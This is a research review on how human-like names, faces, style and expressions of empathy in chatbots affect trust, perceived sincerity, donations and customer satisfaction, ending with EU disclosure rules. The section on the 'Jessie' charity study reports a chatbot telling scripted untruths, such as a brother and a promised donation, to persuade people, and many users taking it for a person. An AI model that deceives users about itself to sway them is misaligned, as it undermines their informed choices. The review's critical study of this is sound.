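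Reani and colleagues also compared individual versions of the adviser. The version with all three human-like cues scored 0.57 points higher than the version with none, and 0.65 points higher than the version with the human photograph and the name David but machine-like communication. Adding a face and a name to machine-like text therefore did not raise the score, which was slightly but not significantly lower than that of the fully machine-like version.

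The researchers measured two kinds of self-reported trust. Cognitive trust is confidence in the adviser's competence and reliability, and affective trust is a feeling that the adviser is warm and cares about the user. Neither the name nor any other cue, alone or in combination, significantly changed either kind. A comparison of two groups of 628 has a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small, so any effect of the name on trust is probably smaller than that. The study was less sensitive to interactions and could have missed a modest increase in trust from the name in only one style.

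The comparison also made an effect of the human name easier to find, because "bot#156" both lacks a human name and reminds people that they are talking to a machine. A more ordinary label, such as "Investment assistant", might have differed even less from "David" in its effects. On the other hand, people absorbed in a financial task may barely have noticed the adviser's name, and a chatbot that keeps using its name might get a different result.

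The scale for perceived humanness could also have missed an effect of the name. In *The right kind of human-like*, Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026) analysed responses from 373 people and divided perceived human-likeness into appearance, capacity (such as the capacity to think or feel) and personality. Reani and colleagues used a four-item scale of how human-like the adviser seemed. A name might make a chatbot's personality seem warmer without raising that score. However, the name also did not change affective trust, which covers warmth.

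### Perceived risk and financial knowledge

Participants also rated how risky it would be to follow the recommendation. Reani and colleagues do not report testing whether the name affected this rating. They analyse perceived humanness instead, because people differ in how human-like they find the same interface. The results on risk are therefore correlations.

People who found the adviser more human-like also trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Higher cognitive trust went with lower perceived risk, and the abstract's conclusion that anthropomorphism indirectly reduces risk perception is based on this link. Overall, though, people who found the adviser more human-like thought its advice slightly more risky (a correlation of 0.10).

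Even if every link in this chain is causal, a designer could not make an investment feel noticeably safer by this route. A one-point rise in perceived humanness goes with 0.218 points more cognitive trust, and a one-point rise in cognitive trust goes with 0.32 points less perceived risk. The name raised perceived humanness by 0.007 points, so it would lower perceived risk by 0.007 × 0.218 × 0.32, or about 0.0005 points on a seven-point scale. The communication style raised perceived humanness by 0.29 points, which would lower perceived risk by only about 0.02 points.

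The association between perceived humanness and perceived risk differed with how participants rated their own knowledge of finance. Among those who rated it low, each extra point of perceived humanness went with 0.09 points less perceived risk through cognitive trust, and the direct association was 0.04 points more risk, which was not significant. Among those who rated it high, each extra point went with 0.06 points less perceived risk through cognitive trust but 0.16 points more directly. With both routes combined, finding the adviser more human-like went with slightly less perceived risk in the low-knowledge group and slightly more in the high-knowledge group.

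The indirect effect for knowledgeable people is positive in the abstract but negative in the results section. It is also uncertain whether knowledge changes the direct association with risk, because the relevant term is significant in only some of the paper's models. The finding that knowledgeable people's trust depends less on perceived humanness is more consistent across the models. These results do not show that a name works better on novices, because Reani and colleagues tested how knowledge altered the role of perceived humanness, not of the name.

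### An earlier result that disagrees

Reani and colleagues (2026) took their scenario and interface from *Convincing or Odd* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), and the papers share two authors. Bao and colleagues found that identity cues, meaning the name, significantly affected perceived humanness, as did communication. Pictures mattered less than they had expected from earlier research. Reani and colleagues describe their results as in line with this work, but the two experiments found different effects for the name.

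One of the results could be due to chance. Names may also have lost some of their effect as people have grown used to named chatbots. The 2026 estimate is precise and more recent, so it is the better guide to how people now react to a name like David on a financial adviser, although it covers only one name in one setting.

Bao and colleagues also found that the name or picture and the style of communication could compensate for each other, so a cue may add less when another is already present. Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl (2021), in *Texting with Humanlike Conversational Agents*, report nearly the opposite for some combinations. In their online experiment, non-verbal cues made a chatbot seem less human when used alone, but more human when combined with verbal cues or human identity cues. A name might then be useful mainly as support for other cues. The data on David give little support to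 this idea, at least for trust.

### A name and a face against a brand

Tsai and Chuan (2024), in *How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?*, varied a chatbot's human identity and conversational style in an experiment on 168 people in Taiwan. Participants chatted for at least three minutes with a chatbot for the drinks company Red Bull, which offered them short videos. Half met Xiao-Luo, which had a human name and a cartoon human face, and half met "Red Bull's bot", which had a picture of the product. Because the name and the face changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects, though it can separate the effect of human identity from that of style.

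Tsai and Chuan also varied how sociable the chatbot was. The more sociable version asked participants how their day was going, addressed them by name, and used emojis and jokey pictures. The plainer version was friendly but brief, and replied "great" when a participant liked a video.

The sociable style raised ratings of warmth from 4.3 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale, and ratings of entertainment from 4.1 to 4.5. The name and face lowered both ratings. Xiao-Luo averaged 3.8 for warmth, against 5.3 for the Red Bull bot, and 3.0 for entertainment, against 5.5. Yet 103 other people had rated Xiao-Luo as much more human-like in a pretest (3.9 against 2.1).

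Style also interacted with the bot's name and face. Xiao-Luo seemed much warmer with the sociable style (4.5) than with the plain one (3.1), while style made no significant difference to the warmth of the Red Bull bot. Tsai and Chuan advise companies that use a human name and face to write sociable messages. But even the sociable Xiao-Luo scored below the Red Bull bot's average for warmth, so on these figures a company would do better to leave out the name and face.

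Tsai and Chuan suggest that a human name and face led people to expect a fluent conversation, which a template-based chatbot could not provide. They ran the experiment in late 2019, and a language model would come closer to meeting that expectation. They also suggest that people enjoyed the contrast between a chatty manner and an obvious machine.

Their third explanation, the brand, may be the most important. "Red Bull's bot" had a brand name and a product picture, so people who already liked the drink may have liked the chatbot more because of it. The gaps of 1.5 and 2.5 points are far larger than the effect of the conversation itself, so it is hard to believe that the human name and face caused all of the harm. A third version with neither a human identity nor a brand would have helped show how much each contributed.

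### Gender and other associations

A human name usually indicates a gender and often suggests a nationality or an age. Emma and Iris are women's names and David is a man's, while ChatBotX and bot#156 have no gender, so each of these comparisons changed gender along with humanness. Waytz and colleagues list gender as one of their cues, but their design does not estimate its effect separately, and neither do the designs of Araujo or of Reani and colleagues. Bae and colleagues warn that using a female portrait may have biased how people saw the chatbot's personality, and they recommend testing other genders.

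To separate the effect of a human name from the effect of the gender it implies, an experimenter would need to attach men's names, women's names and a genderless label to the same replies. Several names for each gender would be better than one, because participants may associate "David" with a particular person or sort of adviser. The task could also matter if people hold gender stereotypes about who is good with money and who is good at comforting others.

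People may also judge human characteristics differently in a person than in a program. *The Effect of Humanizing Robo-Advisors on Investor Judgments* describes an experiment in which investors received recommendations from either a human adviser or a robo-adviser, a program that gives financial advice. Investors were more likely to follow the human adviser when it showed more human characteristics, but less likely to follow the robo-adviser when it did. These results suggest that a name that makes a person more persuasive could make a program less so, perhaps because investors want a program to be good at calculation and see a human manner as irrelevant to that.

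## Perceived sincerity and the belief that the chatbot is a person

In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had a chatbot ask 790 people to give some or all of a $2 payment to the charity Save the Children. One version of the chatbot put "Jessie" in front of each message and the other put "Jessie (bot)". Because both versions had the same human name, the experiment tested the effect of revealing that Jessie is a program, not the effect of the name. Novozhilova and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that a human name makes a chatbot seem more competent, confident, sincere and warm.

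Shi and colleagues report in their abstract that the chatbot's "perceived identity" affected all four ratings. This phrase refers to participants' own answers after the chat, not to the label they saw. The two are easy to confuse because Shi and colleagues call the plain label a human identity.

### Two labels for the same chatbot

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They filled in a personality survey, chatted with Jessie, rated it, and then privately entered the amount they wanted to give. The researchers took that amount out of their payment. The label appeared in front of every message, so each person saw it at least ten times.

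Jessie followed a fixed agenda. Depending on a separate random assignment, it opened with two questions about charity (such as "Have you heard of Save the Children?"), two that the researchers classed as personal (such as "Do you have kids?"), all four, or none. It then worked through a list of appeals, from facts about the charity to emotional pleas and personal stories. Shi and colleagues took the wording from earlier conversations in which people had tried to persuade other people, so some lines were untrue when a program used them. For example, Jessie could promise to donate to Save the Children, or mention that it and its brother had replaced birthday gifts with donations.

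Overall, 45% of participants donated, compared with 54% in the earlier study with human persuaders. The label made almost no difference to whether participants thought they had talked to a person. In the "Jessie" group 34.3% thought so, compared with 36.1% in the "Jessie (bot)" group, a gap so small that it could easily be chance.

The label did not significantly change ratings of competence, confidence, sincerity or warmth either. Of the seven ratings that Shi and colleagues tested, only naturalness changed significantly, with people who saw "(bot)" finding the replies slightly more natural. The researchers suggest that the label lowered people's expectations, which is plausible, but one significant result among seven could also be due to chance. The result for sincerity is more surprising, since anyone who took the label seriously had good reason to doubt the story about the brother.

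The label had no clear effect on donations in the full sample. With about 395 people per label, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in donation rates extends about seven percentage points either side of the estimate, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

People's beliefs about Jessie, by contrast, predicted nearly every outcome. Those who thought Jessie was a person rated it higher on all four impressions and were more likely to donate. The coefficient for donating was 0.44, or an odds ratio of about 1.55. Given the overall donation rate of 45%, this means roughly 52% of those who believed Jessie was a person donated, compared with 41% of those who believed it was a bot.

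| Comparison | What sorted people into groups | Donations | Four impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jessie (bot)" against "Jessie", everyone | random assignment | no clear difference | no significant difference |
| Believed in a person against believed in a bot, everyone | their own judgement | higher (0.44) | all higher |
| "Jessie (bot)" against "Jessie", only people who believed the label | assignment and their own judgement | lower (−0.52) | all lower |

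### Belief may follow from the conversation

Shi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's perceived identity affects donations, but its displayed identity does not. Their data fit this conclusion, but the researchers asked people what they believed only after the chat, so the decision to donate could also have influenced the belief.

Refusing to donate could instead have made Jessie seem like a machine, because the chatbot's agenda treated refusals differently. When someone agreed to donate, Jessie asked how much, asked whether they would consider giving more, and said goodbye. When someone refused, Jessie kept making new appeals until it ran out. One participant judged Jessie to be a bot because it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly". This could produce a link between believing Jessie was a person and donating, even if the belief had no influence on giving.

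Impressions of Jessie may also lead to the belief that it is a person, rather than result from it. Another participant believed Jessie was a person because it had asked about being a parent and "seemed very warm and interested in my life". Shi and colleagues ran a model in this direction and found that people who rated Jessie as competent, natural and persuasive were more likely to think it was human. Belief could also reflect differences between people, since a trusting person might be readier both to take Jessie for a person and to give to charity.

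The label changed few people's minds about what Jessie was, so random assignment did not help to separate these explanations. The experiment therefore gives almost no information about how changing that belief would affect donations.

### Why dropping the doubters does not help

Shi and colleagues next restricted the analysis to people whose belief matched the label. This makes some sense, since a label is unlikely to affect people who don't believe it. In this smaller sample, the "(bot)" label was associated with fewer donations (a coefficient of −0.52, or an odds ratio of about 0.6) and lower ratings on all four impressions.

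The restriction removed about half of all participants. It excluded the two thirds of the "Jessie" group who had thought they were talking to a bot, but only the third or so of the "Jessie (bot)" group who had thought they were talking to a person. Everyone left in the "Jessie" group therefore believed they had talked to a person, and everyone left in the "Jessie (bot)" group believed they had talked to a bot. Comparing the labels then also means comparing people who reached different conclusions about their partner.

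This can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose, for example, that 100 people see each label and the label influences no one.

| Invented group | "Jessie" | "Jessie (bot)" |
|---|---|---|
| Believed in a person | 18 of 35 donated | 18 of 35 donated |
| Believed in a bot | 27 of 65 donated | 27 of 65 donated |
| Everyone | 45 of 100 (45%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Only people who believed the label | 18 of 35 (51%) | 27 of 65 (42%) |

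The last row has a gap of about ten percentage points, although the two groups behaved identically. The same problem arises in medical trials when researchers exclude patients who did not take their pills, because those who did may differ in other ways.

The size of the published result also fits this explanation. If the label had no effect and belief was equally linked to donating under both labels, the full-sample coefficient of 0.44 for belief would alone produce a coefficient of about −0.44 for the "(bot)" label in the reduced sample. The reported −0.52 is well within the margin of error of that figure, so the reduced sample adds almost no evidence that the label influenced donations.

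### People who suspected that "Jessie" was a bot

In the full sample, people who saw "Jessie" and believed it was a person were the most likely to donate, and people who saw "Jessie" but suspected a bot were the least likely. Among those who saw "Jessie (bot)", people who believed it was a person also donated more often than those who suspected a bot, but both groups' donation rates fell between these extremes. This pattern is harder to dismiss because, if the label had no effect and the same kinds of people had doubts under each label, people who suspected a bot should have donated equally often under both labels. The interaction between label and suspicion was statistically significant.

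Shi and colleagues connect this with the uncanny valley and think people may feel uncomfortable with a program that seems to have a human identity. People may also have resented what looked like an attempt to fool them. The researchers report no measure of discomfort or of feeling deceived, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, an honest label would help with people who would have recognised the chatbot anyway and hurt with people who would not, and the two effects could roughly cancel out in the full sample.

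About 66% and 64% of the two groups believed they were talking to a bot, which lends some support to this reading because it suggests that the doubters in each group were similar. But the people behind those percentages may still have differed. The label may have told some participants that Jessie was a bot, while others may have thought the replies too good for the bot they had been led to expect. Without a label, people had to work out from the conversation that Jessie was a program. Those who did may have had an especially clumsy conversation, which could have put them off donating. The chatbot did misread some messages, classifying only 84% correctly even after the researchers added hand-written rules.

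Personal questions followed a similar pattern. People who thought Jessie was a person donated more after she had asked about their lives, but the questions did not increase donations among people who thought she was a bot. Because the questions were randomly assigned, this is better evidence than the overall link between belief and giving. However, a personal question could also change whether someone thought Jessie was a person, as it did for the participant who mentioned being asked about parenthood, so the people who thought this may differ between sets of questions.

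### Sincerity and donating

Shi and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between sincerity ratings and donating (0.12), although people who find a human-like chatbot sincere should donate more if sincerity is what makes it persuasive. A correlation of that size accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in who donated. The correlations for competence (0.20) and warmth (0.17) were significant but also small.

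These figures come from the reduced sample, which probably inflates them. People who believed the chatbot was a person gave higher ratings and donated more often, so combining them with people who believed it was a bot creates a correlation between ratings and donations, even if ratings don't influence donations within either group.

The lack of significance should not carry too much weight, because Shi and colleagues corrected for the number of correlations they tested. With about 390 people, the correlation of 0.12 between perceived sincerity and receiving money would have passed the usual threshold without that correction. The data also cannot show that warmth matters while sincerity does not, because the two ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with each other and the gap between their correlations with receiving money (0.17 for warmth, 0.12 for sincerity) is too small to interpret. The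 data do rule out a strong link between seeming sincere and receiving money, at least for this chatbot.

Some participants promised Jessie a donation and then privately entered a different amount, sometimes $0. In the reduced sample, people who believed Jessie was a person had about twice the odds of such a mismatch. Shi and colleagues suggest that people felt social pressure to appear generous to another person but not to a bot. Part of the difference may also arise because people who never promise anything have less opportunity to break a promise. Even so, a charity that counted promises made in the chat would overstate donations, perhaps most for the chatbot that seemed most human.

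### Perceived humanness and trust in the company

In two studies published together in 2022, Lincoln Lu, Tom Kelleher and their colleagues, mostly at the University of Florida, examined real company chats. In the first, 172 people chatted with human agents or chatbots from companies such as Amazon and Best Buy. According to the University of Florida's *Are you talking to a chatbot?*, 63 (37%) could not tell which it was. Some mistook a program for a person, and others did the reverse. Kelleher says people make the second mistake because human agents can follow a script so closely that they seem mechanical.

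The university's account reports that higher perceived humanness "led to greater consumer trust in the companies", whether the agent was a person or a program. The UF College of Journalism and Communications' *Perceived Humanness of Online Chat Agents* attributes this finding to the second study and describes it more cautiously, as an association. That study had 375 participants, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Consumer Perceived Humanness of Online Organizational Agents*, so the often-quoted figure of 172 belongs to a different part of the work.

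In Kelleher's explanation of the link, customers who have a natural conversation with a chatbot infer that the company has spent time or money on the relationship, and they trust the company more for that reason. On this account, a good chatbot can earn trust in the same way as a well-designed shop, even if everyone knows the chatbot is a program.

The evidence for this chain is still correlational. A company that provides good service may have both better chats and more trusting customers, and people who already like a company may judge its chat more kindly. The questionnaire also combines anthropomorphism and social presence with a "conversational human voice", which the UF College of Journalism and Communications describes as how natural and engaging the interaction is. Like other humanness scales, the questionnaire may therefore partly measure how much people enjoyed the chat.

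The outcome was also trust in the company to treat customers well, whereas most designers care about whether users trust the chatbot's answers. The Institute for Public Relations reports that people who perceived the agent as a machine were less likely to trust it, but this finding too relies on people's own judgement of what they were talking to.

Believing that a chatbot is a person is a separate judgement from finding it human-like, and a user can call it very human-like while knowing it is a program. Ischen and colleagues recommend combining direct and indirect measures of human-likeness because these measures draw on different judgements.

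### When sympathy sounds false

A chatbot that expresses sympathy may seem kind but insincere. In *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, Seitz (2024) measured warmth separately from perceived authenticity, which is close to sincerity. To measure authenticity, Seitz asked whether the chatbot seemed to fake its identity, or to fake its behaviour to please the user.

Seitz ran three experiments. In the first, 355 people imagined having a chest pain that spread to their arms and described it to a healthcare chatbot, which concluded that muscle tension was the most likely cause. Seitz randomly assigned them to a chatbot that expressed understanding, expressed sympathy, offered help, or did none of these. The chatbot had no human name or picture. In the second experiment, with 345 people, the chatbot had the name Jan and a photograph of a male doctor. In the third, 361 people watched a recorded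 text chat between a patient and a human doctor who used almost the same words as the chatbot.

The table gives average warmth and then average authenticity, both on seven-point scales.

| Typical line | Unnamed chatbot | Chatbot "Jan" with photo | Human doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expression of empathy | 4.2 / 5.5 | 4.6 / 5.0 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| "I can well understand your concerns" | 4.9 / 4.4 | 5.1 / 4.2 | 5.6 / 5.2 |
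| "I am sorry to hear that" | 4.9 / 4.6 | 5.0 / 4.2 | 5.7 / 5.0 |
| "I will give my best to help you" | 4.8 / 4.9 | 5.0 / 4.8 | 5.5 / 5.0 |

Every kind of empathy made the chatbots seem warmer. Claims to understand or to feel sorry also made them seem less authentic, by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Offers of help lowered perceived authenticity less, and with Jan the drop was not significant. Seitz explains this with research on how people perceive minds, which finds that they credit machines with some ability to think and plan but hardly any ability to feel. An offer of help involves no claim about feelings, so it fits better with what people expect of a program.

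Researchers can miss changes in sincerity if they measure it together with warmth. In the "Jessie" experiment, people who found the chatbot warm usually found it sincere as well, and Kelly's warmth scale included the word "sincere". But changing a few sentences in Seitz's chatbots made them seem warmer and less authentic, and a combined score would have hidden the drop in authenticity.

People similarly rated Jan, the chatbot with a human name and photograph, as warmer but less authentic than the unnamed chatbot. Across the four versions, Jan averaged 4.9 for warmth and 4.5 for authenticity, while the unnamed chatbot averaged 4.7 and 4.8. The authenticity result is the opposite of what we would expect if a human name made a chatbot seem more sincere. It is only suggestive, because the name and photograph came together and Seitz recruited the two samples separately instead of randomly assigning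 people between them.

None of the expressions of empathy had a significant total effect on people's willingness to trust the chatbot or their intention to use it. Seitz attributes this to positive and negative effects cancelling each other out. In the statistical model for the unnamed chatbot, expressing understanding raised the intention to use it by 0.21 points through warmth and trust, but lowered it by 0.25 points through authenticity and trust.

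The experiment with the human doctor casts some doubt on that explanation. The doctor's empathy raised warmth without lowering authenticity, so trust should have risen, but it did not rise significantly. The effect may have been too small to detect with about 90 people per version. Alternatively, warmth may contribute less to trust than the model estimates, because the link between them is only a correlation.

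Another weakness of the human comparison is that Seitz excluded 61 of the 454 participants because they thought the doctor was a chatbot. If some of them thought so because the doctor's sympathy sounded false, excluding them would hide a loss of authenticity. Participants also watched this chat instead of taking part in it, and the doctor replied more slowly than the chatbots. A difference between sympathy from a person and from a program is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from comparing different lines from the same chatbot.

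### Disclosure rules and the value of this evidence

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI. Providers must give this notice at the start of the first interaction, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* points out that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that delayed other parts of the Act, did not change this duty.

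An exception covers cases where the use of AI is obvious, but Reed Smith's *Always read the label* advises companies to assume that general-purpose chatbots and help-desk assistants do not qualify. Vague labels are not enough either. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines reject references to an "assistant", and Ropes & Gray give "agent" as another example.

The duty is to give notice, so a company can still call its chatbot Jessie. But a charity in the EU that used the plain "Jessie" label, with no other notice, would probably break the rule. The highest donation rate in the experiment came from people who saw that label and believed Jessie was a person, and a charity cannot lawfully set out to create that combination. Findings about people who knew they were talking to a program are more useful to a charity. Among participants who believed Jessie was a bot, each extra point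 of perceived competence on a five-point scale was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of donating. This is a correlation, but it does not depend on anyone mistaking the chatbot for a person.

Some users will still mistake a chatbot for a person despite a notice. More than a third of the people who saw "Jessie (bot)" at least ten times still thought they were talking to a person, which Shi and colleagues call concerning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that the notice should help people avoid over-reliance and "calibrate their trust". A notice that many users overlook or disbelieve does not do this, even if it technically complies with the rule.

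Studies of undisclosed chatbots will continue to appear, because the Act exempts systems used only for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of a test of whether people can tell an AI from a human in a spoken conversation. The exemption does not cover systems that also have other uses, so a bank could not remove the notice from its customer chatbot to run an experiment. In the EU, studies in which users do not know what they are talking to will therefore come mainly from laboratories and online panels.

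Some customers will still correctly believe that a person is writing to them, even though AI drafted the words. The guidelines do not require a notice when a human agent properly reviews an AI's draft and sends it. The Florida finding about trust in companies could apply to these services, since it covered human agents as well as chatbots.

The randomised comparison of all participants found no clear drop in donations when users were told they were talking to a bot, although the reduced "Jessie" sample seems to show one. Shi and colleagues describe their label as a conservative test, because it added only one short word, and expect a stronger notice to have stronger effects. An EU-style notice at the start of a chat might change more people's beliefs than "(bot)" did, so it could still reduce donations.

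## Average effects across studies and the conditions that reverse them

The experiments on style and names found gains, losses and null results, many of them in small samples. A meta-analysis combines such results into an average that gives more weight to more precise studies. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) is a meta-analysis of experiments that varied human-like cues in text chatbots. It covers 800 effect sizes from 142 papers, with 41,642 participants in 199 datasets. The outcomes include perceptions, attitudes, rapport, trust and behaviour.

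On average, people responded somewhat better to the more human-like chatbot. Klein found a Hedges' *g* (Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples) of 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.44). If responses follow a bell curve, the average person using the human-like version responds more favourably than about 64% of people using the plain one, compared with 50% if the cues had no effect.

An experiment needs about 120 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. The furniture-shop experiment on informal wording had about 60. Small experiments miss many real effects, and those that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the effect. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the average across studies will be too high. Klein reduced this publication bias by also searching for unpublished studies, but could not find results that nobody wrote up.

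### Variation around the average

Klein's confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of effects a designer might get. If every dataset had measured the same underlying effect, the interval for 41,642 people would extend only about 0.02 on either side of the average. It extends about 0.085, so most of its width must come from differences between studies.

If the datasets are treated as two-group comparisons of equal size, a rough calculation puts the standard deviation of the underlying effects at about 0.6. With an average effect of 0.36, human-like cues would then have a negative effect in roughly a quarter of the datasets. That share depends on the assumptions, but wide variation fits Klein's conclusion that human-like features help to varying degrees and under different conditions.

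The overall average also combines people's ratings with their behaviour. A *g* of 0.36 could come from equal gains in both, or from larger gains in ratings and almost none in behaviour, so it is not by itself evidence that a friendlier chatbot sells more.

The same problem affects *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey* (Yanxia, Shijia and Yuyang, 2023), which combined 82 samples from 42 articles. It found that human-like chatbots improved the "customer journey", a term that covers both attitudes and behaviour. It also tested for the fear and disgust that the uncanny valley predicts, but found no effect on negative attitudes. The benefit depended on the result of the service, the chatbot's gender and the source of the sample. The influence of the service result agrees with Kelly's finding that a social style raised satisfaction more when the chatbot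 solved the problem.

### Pooled correlations

Some meta-analyses start from users' perceptions instead of design choices. Blut and colleagues (2021) examined what leads customers to anthropomorphise robots, chatbots and algorithms, and what follows when they do. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) reports that their work covered 71 articles and 3,404 effect sizes, over four times as many as Klein's. Law and colleagues summarise its main result: design features affect how human a machine seems, which affects people's intention to use it. Perceived intelligence, usefulness and trust help to explain the effect on intention.

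*Bridging the trust gap* (Gupta and Chauhan, 2026) combined correlations from 40 publications and found that people who saw a chatbot as more human-like also trusted it more. This link was stronger in Eastern cultures and weaker in more individualistic ones. In Western cultures, trust depended more on how useful people found the chatbot. Because the analysis compares correlations, not the effects of adding a cue, it doesn't show that human-like cues build more trust in Eastern countries. Countries may also differ in which chatbots people use and how they answer rating scales.

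The human name David, for example, had no detectable effect on trust in the financial adviser, even though perceived humanness and trust were correlated. The same study could therefore contribute a null effect to a meta-analysis of experiments and a correlation to a meta-analysis of correlations. Combining more studies makes the estimated correlation more precise but doesn't rule out other explanations for it. For instance, good answers could make a chatbot seem both more human and more trustworthy.

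### Comparisons with human staff

Gelbrich and colleagues pooled mostly randomised comparisons, but these were between machines and human employees. Their 943 effect sizes come from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms. Customers responded slightly worse to machines, with an average correlation of −0.13 (*d* of about −0.26). For chatbots alone, the correlation was −0.12.

A designer cannot use this gap to decide whether to make a chatbot more human-like. If giving the agent a name raises satisfaction with a chatbot from 4.0 to 4.4 and with a human employee from 5.0 to 5.4, the name improves both, but the gap stays at 1.0. Gelbrich and colleagues similarly note that customers also respond better to human employees who use their names. Customers might also prefer a person for reasons that no chatbot design can change, such as the authority to grant a refund.

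The analysis is still useful because it separates ratings from behaviour. Across all machines, the average correlation was −0.23 for warmth and −0.19 for opinions of the agent, but only between −0.04 and −0.01 for different kinds of behaviour. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of machines but choose them or buy from them as readily as they do with people.

However, only 92 of the 943 effect sizes concern behaviour, and only eight of those involve chatbots. For purchases and similar behaviour towards the company, the margin of error for chatbots includes a correlation of 0.2 in either direction. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that people treat chatbots and human staff alike.

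Gelbrich and colleagues found that the human advantage was smaller in studies where the chatbot had a name. The difference was about 0.19 on a scale close to that of the correlations, which is more than the whole average gap. This seems to contradict the null result for the name "David". But the studies with named chatbots may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the name could be any distinctive label, not necessarily a human name. The experiment that randomly assigned "David" is better evidence of what a human name does. Chatbots with a more human-like picture had a larger disadvantage, but those studies may also have differed in other ways.

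Chatbots did relatively better in embarrassing situations and when the outcome was bad for the customer. Gelbrich and colleagues suggest that people do not expect a machine to judge them and take a refusal from one less personally. Making a chatbot seem more human could weaken those advantages, though comparisons with human staff do not test this.

Other reviews compare people with machines in the same way. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) covers 162 studies of matched interactions. The published version, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, reports notable differences in prosociality, morality and how people perceived their partners. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) analyses 1,191 effect sizes on perceived humanness,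 warmth and competence, and notes that customers still tend to react more negatively to machines. None of this work measures the effect of adding a cue to a chatbot.

### How a cue raises expectations

*Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) studied one way human-like cues can do harm. It argues that a name and a face lead customers to credit a chatbot with more ability to plan and act, so they start the conversation expecting more help. If the chatbot then gives the same service as a plain one, it falls further short of their expectations (an expectancy violation). How customers react to the disappointment depends partly on their mood.

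Crolic and colleagues tested this with 171 people who imagined wanting to buy a camera before a trip. Participants chatted with either the "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had an avatar and called itself "I". The chatbot gave a vague answer about the camera's video stabilisation and said that someone would contact them about delivery. Before the chat, participants rated how much they expected the chatbot to take action, be proactive and calm them down. Afterwards, they rated how much it had done so.

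| Chatbot | Expected before the chat | Judged after the chat | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Customer Service Center | 4.94 | 4.09 | 0.85 |
| Jamie | 5.50 | 3.88 | 1.62 |

Performance fell short of expectations by 0.77 points more for Jamie on the seven-point scale. Higher expectations account for 0.56 of those points, and slightly lower ratings of Jamie's performance account for the other 0.21. The difference in performance ratings was not statistically significant. Participants therefore rated the two performances about equally but had expected more from Jamie.

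### Anger and disappointment

Half of these participants had read a more irritating version of the story, in which they waited on hold, were passed between employees and had to call twice. Their anger did not significantly change the size of the shortfall, but Jamie made them less willing to buy the camera. Crolic and colleagues explain this with research suggesting that angry people are quicker to blame others and retaliate.

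They ran several similar experiments, most with the same two kinds of chatbot. The table gives average satisfaction on a scale of one to five stars and the other outcomes on seven-point scales.

| Customer's situation | Outcome | Plain chatbot | Jamie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | satisfaction | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Sad | satisfaction | 1.90 | 2.53 |
| Angry | satisfaction | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Angry | intention to buy | 3.57 | 2.73 |
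| Angry, question left open | opinion of the company | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Angry, no warning | opinion of the company | 4.63 | 3.90 |
| Angry, warned not to expect much | opinion of the company | 4.25 | 4.32 |

The first and last differences are not statistically significant. Since sad customers preferred Jamie, a bad mood alone does not reverse the effect. An experiment with equal numbers of angry and sad customers could produce an average effect near zero even though the cues affected both groups.

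When the chatbot answered both questions fully, angry customers thought equally well of the company whichever chatbot they used. This is what the theory predicts, because a chatbot that meets high expectations causes no disappointment. But the test of whether a full answer changed the effect of the cues fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

That experiment also included a version of Jamie without the avatar. Angry customers who did not get a full answer from it rated the company 4.69 on average, between the scores for the plain chatbot and the full Jamie but not significantly different from either. Crolic and colleagues interpret the steady decline in scores as a sign that the effects of the cues add up. The experiment does not show what the name contributed, because the version without the avatar still combined the name with first-person wording.

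The warning in the last row provides the best evidence that expectations matter, because Crolic and colleagues assigned it at random. It told customers that the chatbot would do its best but that they should not get their "hopes too high". This lowered expectations of Jamie from 5.34 to 3.73 and removed Jamie's disadvantage. But the warning also included the words "I'm just a bot", so it may have worked partly by making Jamie seem less human. It did not improve opinions of the company overall, and the highest average opinion came from angry customers who used the plain chatbot without a warning. A company expecting angry customers would therefore do at least as well by removing the avatar and the name as by warning customers about the chatbot.

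The statistical test of the whole mechanism is less convincing. Crolic and colleagues estimated that Jamie's indirect effect on angry customers' intention to buy, through their expectations, was 0.07, compared with a total drop of 0.84 points. This indirect effect did not differ significantly between angry and neutral customers, although in their theory anger turns disappointment into punishment. The estimate is also positive, even though intention to buy fell, so either the researchers coded the two chatbots in reverse or higher expectations went with a greater willingness to buy.

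Crolic and colleagues found a similar pattern in real conversations. They examined 461,689 sessions with a phone company's chatbot, which had a woman's name, a cartoon portrait and a page about its likes and dislikes. Customers rated about 7.5% of the sessions. The researchers used software to measure anger from the words customers typed, and counted how often customers used the chatbot's name as a sign that they were treating it like a person. Using the name was associated with lower satisfaction among angry customers but not among those who showed no anger.

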